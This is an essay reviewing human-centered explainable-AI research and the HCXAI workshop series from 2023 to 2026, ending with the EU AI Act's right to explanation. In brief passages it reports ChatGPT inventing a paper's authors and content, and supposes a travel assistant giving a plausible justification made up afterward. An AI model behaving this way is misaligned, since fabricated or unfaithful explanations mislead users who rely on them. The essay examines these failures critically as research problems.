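Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, looked for ways to improve AI explanations by watching experts give their own. AI systems that read chest x-rays commonly explain a result with a heat map, a colored overlay that marks the parts of the image that most affected the classification. One of the paper's examples pairs a heat map with the label "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) and a probability of 0.824. A doctor can see which areas affected the classification, but not what the model detected there or why that would indicate fluid.

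Kaufman and Kirsh observed seven radiologists and six residents explaining 12 chest x-rays to other practitioners. They transcribed the explanations and divided them into short segments by the type of information each conveyed. In their simplified example, the speaker first points out a blob, then calls it a "ground glass opacity" (a standard term for a hazy patch in the lung) and mentions its hazy shape to help the listener see it. The speaker then infers an infection such as COVID, given the pandemic, and proposes a follow-up CT scan. The speaker also hedges ("might be") and allows that the blob could be an artifact of the image.

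So the expert moves in steps from what is visible to what to do about it, and the listener can object at any step. A heat map provides only the first step. Kaufman and Kirsh propose that XAI systems follow the same order as human experts, naming findings in radiologists' own terms, offering alternatives and suggesting what to do next. A system could reveal the detail gradually to avoid overwhelming people.

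They were also struck that practitioners included every type of segment regardless of the audience's expertise. They infer that everyone needs some baseline of information, but speakers may include things that listeners don't need. The paper reports no counts of the segments, and nobody compared the proposed explanations with heat maps. To compare them, researchers would have to show radiologists both kinds, for correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, and see which helped them catch more errors.

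The bigger problem, which Ehsan and Riedl already had with *Frogger*, is that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kaufman and Kirsh explain that a diagnostic model applies statistical measures to the whole image, and that these need not correspond to anything a person could describe. If they don't, an explanation that mentions hazy shapes and opacities may give a radiologist's reasons for the diagnosis instead of the model's. It would be easier to follow than a heat map, but also more persuasive when the model was wrong. Kaufman and Kirsh want users to be able to "cross-examine" the AI, which requires answers that depend on what the model actually did. One way to get such answers is to build a model that first detects findings such as opacities and then derives its diagnosis from them. Kaufman and Kirsh mention earlier work in that direction, which grouped pixels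 into shapes that a system might relate to radiological concepts.

### Response-ability

The people in these studies were doctors and teachers who use, or might use, AI systems in their work. None of the studies included the patients, students or loan applicants affected by the decisions. *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) starts with the people affected, particularly those who already have the least power.

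Their central term is "response-ability", which they define as "the capacity to critically evaluate and respond to AI systems". The idea comes from feminist theories of knowledge. One of these is Donna Haraway's account of situated knowledge, in which everyone knows the world from a particular position, so all knowledge is partial. A claim becomes accountable when people can tell whose position it comes from. Standpoint theorists add that researchers should prioritize the perspectives of marginalized people, who often see how power works more clearly than those who hold it. Intersectionality is the observation that forms of disadvantage combine. For example, a lender might refuse Black women unusually often even if it treats women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole no worse than others.

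An explanation is usually meant to help someone understand or appropriately trust a decision that somebody else has made. Klumbytė and colleagues want it to put the person in a position to answer back. For example, a bank might refuse a woman a loan because of a gap in her employment, during which she cared for her children. "Your employment history is too short" may be accurate and clear, but it leaves out that someone at the bank chose to use employment gaps as a sign of risk, and that this choice falls harder on women. An explanation designed for response-ability would tell her about the choice, who made it, and how she can dispute it. Designers would notice what the bank's explanation omits if they considered, as Klumbytė and colleagues ask, for whose benefit they generate an explanation and what they leave unexplained.

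Designers should therefore examine what an explanation is supposed to achieve and who holds power in that setting before they choose a method. They should explain the model, the wider system, and the reason for having that system. They should involve marginalized people from the start, in participatory and interactive design, and treat user groups as overlapping rather than describing people only as "women" or "novices". The design team itself should include people from the social sciences and humanities. Designers should also experiment with forms of explanation other than the "rational-cognitive" kind, because Western ideas of rationality are culturally specific and have been used to dismiss some groups as less rational.

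That last step is the least convincing. The paper gives no example of such an explanation, and one that works on people by means other than reasons is hard to distinguish from manipulation. The other steps are more practical, and the emphasis on disputing a decision fits well with Mansi and Riedl's finding that the literature neglects responsibility. But this emphasis risks leaving the work of correcting an unfair system to the people it harms. Klumbytė and colleagues partly answer this by demanding that AI systems actively reduce inequality, a political goal that many companies would not accept. The researchers themselves ask whether profit-oriented systems could adopt their approach.

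They propose no way to test response-ability, but a researcher could test it by giving volunteers a set of loan refusals, some sound and some containing a planted error or an unfair rule. Half of the volunteers would see a standard explanation, and half would see one designed with people from affected groups. The researcher would then measure how many of the bad decisions each half identified and contested successfully. The set should include sound refusals because an explanation that made people contest everything would not have improved their critical judgment. To address the intersectional part of the argument, the study would need enough volunteers to compare combinations such as older immigrant women, which would make it expensive. A field trial at a real lender would be better still because it would include the lender's response.

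Klumbytė and colleagues might be wary of turning this into a standard test, because they think feminist XAI would have to resist scaling up and focus on individual cases. This conflicts with the workshop's goal of transferable evaluation methods, but less than it seems to. An explanation designed for a lender in Kassel need not suit a clinic in rural India, but it makes sense to ask in both places whether people can spot and challenge a bad decision.

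### How usable the papers were

Mansi and Riedl came closest to what the organizers had requested. Their paper offers an analysis framework in the organizers' sense, although it is untested. A product team could use it right away as a checklist by writing next to each item on an explanation screen what they expect the user to do with it. If nobody can think of anything, the item may not belong there.

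Kaufman and Kirsh offered a way of studying explanations and some preliminary design advice, but no software. They think the approach could work in other safety-critical fields, such as autonomous driving, and dividing expert explanations into segments is not specific to x-rays. The approach requires experts who are used to explaining their judgments to one another, though, and they may be harder to find in a field like credit scoring.

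Klumbytė and colleagues wrote mainly a critique, but they address accountability more directly than the other two papers do. They tell designers to ask which communities they are accountable to. They do not say what a community could do if the designers gave a bad answer, and neither do the other papers.

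## What became of the workshop's plans?

The organizers of the 2023 workshop planned to keep the community talking on Discord afterward, use the workshop's website as a public archive, invite participants to write synthesis papers for ACM magazines and, if enough people were interested, explore founding their own conference. By 2026 there was an archive and the workshop had returned every year, but it had not become a conference.

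### Community, archive, papers, conference

The Discord server already existed, so the organizers only had to keep it going. How much people used it after 2023 is unconfirmed. The community lasted and held its sixth workshop in 2026. Ehsan and Andreas Riener helped organize all six. Justin Weisz was the only other member of the 2023 committee still involved, and CHI 2026 lists three newcomers from Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin. That turnover is a good sign, because a series that depends entirely on its founders tends to end when they move on.

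The archive took a better form than the organizers had planned. CHI 2025 still listed the workshop's old web address, where the organizers had posted material from the first two years. Papers from 2026 are on Zenodo, an open repository that gives each file a permanent identifier. Their records share a proceedings label and their file names are numbered, so somebody probably uploaded them as a set. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), one of these papers, cites a 2025 workshop paper that is also on Zenodo.

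The synthesis papers were meant for *Interactions* or *Communications of the ACM* and would have set out open research areas and "grand challenges". None is on record, though participants may have published one without mentioning the workshop. The closest is *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), an essay by two of the organizers, Ehsan and Riedl, which pulls together several years of research. But it appeared at a conference and draws mainly on their own work rather than the workshop discussions.

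The organizers' model for a conference was the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, formerly FAT*), which grew out of a series of workshops. They promised only to explore the idea, and only if a "critical mass" of participants was interested. They may have done so, but they don't mention a conference in their summaries for 2024, 2025 or 2026. By contrast, the organizers of a CHI 2025 workshop on interactive health announced that they were meeting to "prepare and kickstart an independent conference". The HCXAI workshop also had less time in 2026, when it got two 90-minute sessions on one afternoon, compared with the eight hours over two days planned for 2023. Every full-length workshop at CHI 2026 got the same slot, so this doesn't reflect a loss of interest in HCXAI, but it left little time to plan a conference.

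### How the agenda changed

The 2024 workshop was about large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and whether opening the black box was still realistic. Ehsan and colleagues presented it as a continuation of the "coming-of-age story" and asked for the same four products as in 2023, in the same words.

In 2025 the organizers chose four topics: public participation in civic AI, hallucinations (plausible but false output from a language model), audits and public policy, and the Global South. In 2026 they turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The table traces some of the 2023 concerns through the later summaries.

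| Concern in 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Actionable explanations | Kept in 2024, as a call for "actionable interventions" |
| Issues in the Global South | Kept, and one of the four topics in 2025 |
| Who decides which explanations users see | Changed in 2025 to public participation in civic AI |
| Impact assessments and accountability | Changed in 2025 to audits, responsible AI practice and public policy |
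| Pitfalls of standardized metrics | Changed in 2025 to a call for benchmarks |
| Dark patterns | Moved to a workshop at another conference |
| Privacy, hardware, ethics washing, perverse incentives | Not mentioned from 2024 to 2026 |

The last row is weak evidence that the organizers had dropped those subjects, because each later summary is a single paragraph, while the 2023 proposal had room for fifteen questions.

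The most surprising change was on metrics. In 2023 the organizers warned against standardized measures, but two years later they wanted to use "explainability benchmarks" against hallucinations. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers can use to score any model. Benchmarks work better for hallucinations than for explanations in general, because whether a cited paper exists doesn't depend on who is asking. But users can't tell from a good average score whether a particular answer is true.

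Ehsan organized a workshop on dark patterns, called MIRAGE, at the 2026 conference on intelligent user interfaces, ACM IUI, with Simone Stumpf and two researchers from IBM and Nokia Bell Labs. They wanted to define, detect and reduce the harm explanations do, whether intended or not. They sorted the harms by where they arise: errors passed on from the model, over-reliance by the person using it, and a false sense of security in the wider system. These categories are more specific than the 2023 question about "dark-pattern resistant" design, and a company could use them as a checklist.

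### Helping people use a box that stays shut

In February 2023, a relative of Ehsan's who was still in high school asked whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he had co-written. ChatGPT made up the paper's authors and place of publication. The summary also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which had only social and technical ones, and the error was so plausible that Ehsan nearly missed it.

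Ehsan and Riedl use this story to argue that opening the black box is a poor goal for people who use large language models. Companies run ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar models on their own servers and don't let users inspect the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Most users couldn't do anything with those numbers anyway. OpenAI had published research on what causes individual neurons in a language model to activate. But the student needed to know whether he could rely on the summary, and Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would have helped him with his homework.

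The point about access is the weaker one, since anyone can download the parameters of some large models, and a company could let an auditor inspect its own. The point about usefulness holds for raw numbers. But Ehsan and Riedl allow that software might turn those numbers into a picture or summary that a layperson could understand, and a reliable summary could show the student that the model's answer was a guess. Engineers and auditors also have reasons to look inside a model, which a student doesn't share. The argument is therefore a good reason not to offer users raw access, but it does much less to discourage studying how models work.

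Ehsan and Riedl propose three ways to help users without opening the black box. One is "social transparency", in which the system shows what other people did with its recommendations, when and why. In their example, Aziz, a salesman, follows an AI system's suggested price, which comes with a technically sound explanation, and the client walks out. He might have offered a different price if he had seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the system's recommendation, and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl report that AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare found this information helpful for judging how far to trust a system. But colleagues can all make the same mistake, and employers can use a record of everyone's decisions to monitor them. Social transparency also wouldn't have helped the student unless other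 people had already checked the same summary.

Their second proposal is to learn about the model from its inputs and outputs. A program can break a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. The student could have the model name the paper's authors and main terms separately, look up one or two of them, and distrust the whole summary if the model got them wrong. Ehsan and Riedl cite research that Riedl co-wrote, in which challenging a model with such questions helped people decide whether to trust its answer. This seems the most useful of the proposals for someone working alone with a chatbot, although a model can get the easy parts right and still be wrong about the hard one.

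The third is to reveal the system's seams, and the essay explains how a team can find them. The team imagines a failure, such as users accepting bad advice, and asks what it would have to do to cause it. It then traces the cause to a gap between expectation and reality, and decides whether showing users the gap would help them. Asking how to cause a failure gives people a definite task, which is easier than listing everything that might go wrong.

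### Explanations as conversations

A chatbot user who doesn't understand an explanation can ask again. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) think researchers have been slow to take this into account. They credit human-centered work with changing the main question from whether an explanation is faithful to the model to whether it is useful to a person, and with drawing attention to people whom expert explanations exclude. But they argue that even human-centered researchers mostly study charts, highlighted images and summary panels. In the usual experiment, researchers show participants an explanation and measure their reaction, so they don't learn what happens when a participant is confused and wants to ask something.

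One of Mathur and Desai's scenarios concerns Margaret, who is 72 and uses an app to manage her medication. The app flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. When she asks why, it gives her a list of clinical figures, including an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads it twice, puts the phone away and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. The figures are correct, and a static evaluation might well score them highly. Mathur and Desai suggest that the app could have given the information in stages and checked that she was following before it continued.

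In another scenario, a travel assistant recommends a destination to a user named David and justifies it by recalling that he likes the outdoors and is traveling with a child. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those details affected the recommendation or whether the assistant made up a plausible reason afterward. The *Frogger* commentary had the same problem. Conversation makes it worse because people feel listened to when an answer refers to something they said earlier.

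It is also a problem for Ehsan and Riedl, who hold that an explanation can be useful without any access to the model, as long as people can act on it. David can act on his explanation by booking the trip. But if the reason is invented, he will learn nothing about when the assistant is likely to be wrong, which is what explanations were supposed to help people learn.

Mathur and Desai call their paper a provocation. Its scenarios are composites based on earlier studies, and nobody has tested whether Margaret would have called her doctor after a gentler conversation. Mathur and Desai want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether their tone and timing are appropriate, and suggest that measures such as likeability and empathy may matter too. Those two measures need care, because a likeable assistant could get Margaret to call her doctor but could also stop David from checking his recommendation.

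### Why agents need more explanation

Most XAI methods explain one output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, which the person receiving it can still reject. An agent plans a series of steps, uses other software to carry them out and may pass work to other agents. If you ask one to arrange a business trip, it might read your email for the dates, book a flight, reserve a hotel and cancel the meetings that clash. If you then ask why it chose the hotel, it may truthfully answer that it was the cheapest near the venue. But if the agent misread the dates in the first step, that explanation won't reveal the mistake, and by then it has spent the money and told your colleagues that you are away.

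Even small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 67% of the time. A user could check any one step, find it sensible, and still have about a one-in-three chance of a bad result.

The timing of an explanation also matters more. In their summary for CHI 2026, the organizers say that before an agent acts, users need an explanation of the "cascade of actions" it could trigger and the risks involved. They also want users to understand why a response takes so long. They admit that their expanded frameworks "struggle" with these demands.

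*Less Interaction But More Explanation* proposes that agents explain what they are doing and how, what they are uncertain about, and how they are coordinating with others. In the travel example, a note that the agent was unsure of the dates would have helped the user more than any explanation of why it chose the hotel. The paper also recommends letting users choose which explanations they see and when. That makes sense, because a user who has to read a justification for all 20 steps may save little effort by using the agent. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), another workshop paper, addresses the same problem using the psychology of how people look for information.

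Companies have a version of this problem with hundreds of agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes "agent sprawl", in which employees build agents with simple tools faster than the company can keep track of them. Based on the concerns of AI governance professionals, it suggests explanations for when a company sets up an agent and others for when the agent is running. It also offers a first prototype of an "Agentic AI Card" to help companies deploy agents at scale. The paper cites the 2023 "Coming of Age" proposal, which had asked for concrete products of this sort. However, the professionals came from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The stated aim is to help companies "feel at ease" with deploying agents, which a card could do without making the agents any safer.

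### A legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and grading students. The right does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, as data protection law does for some fully automated decisions.

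The organization has to explain clearly and meaningfully the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank might have to tell a rejected applicant, for example, that its system gave her a low score, that a loan officer followed the score, and that her short employment history counted most against her. The bank would not have to disclose how the model works internally.

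When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, this right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that came into force a few days before that date postpone the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, likewise shows the Act applying in part now and in full from 2028. The right is in Article 86, which belongs to the chapter on enforcement and remedies and not the one on high-risk obligations, so it may not be postponed with them. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk. If the rules for classifying systems are also on hold, an applicant may have a right that she can't yet use. The date from which she can rely on it is therefore unconfirmed.

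The workshop's organizers had asked for something broader than Article 86. They wanted to hold the makers of XAI systems accountable, but Article 86 puts the duty on the organization that uses the AI system. They also proposed assessing in advance how an explanation might mislead people, but Article 86 takes effect only after a decision and only for someone who asks. It does not require anyone to check that the applicant understood the explanation or entitle her to a new decision. Unlike the workshop's proposals, however, it is binding. It also leaves open what counts as "meaningful", and to whom, which human-centered researchers say they can answer. They could help courts and regulators if they can turn their findings into a test that a bank could pass or fail.

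AI laws have had a documented influence on research, but there is no documented case of the HCXAI workshops influencing Article 86. *Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval* (Heuss, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the "right to explanation" in the EU and Colorado AI laws as one reason to study how search and recommendation systems reach their results. The organizers of another workshop at CHI 2026, on human oversight, started from the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems and observed that there were no well-defined methods for doing so.
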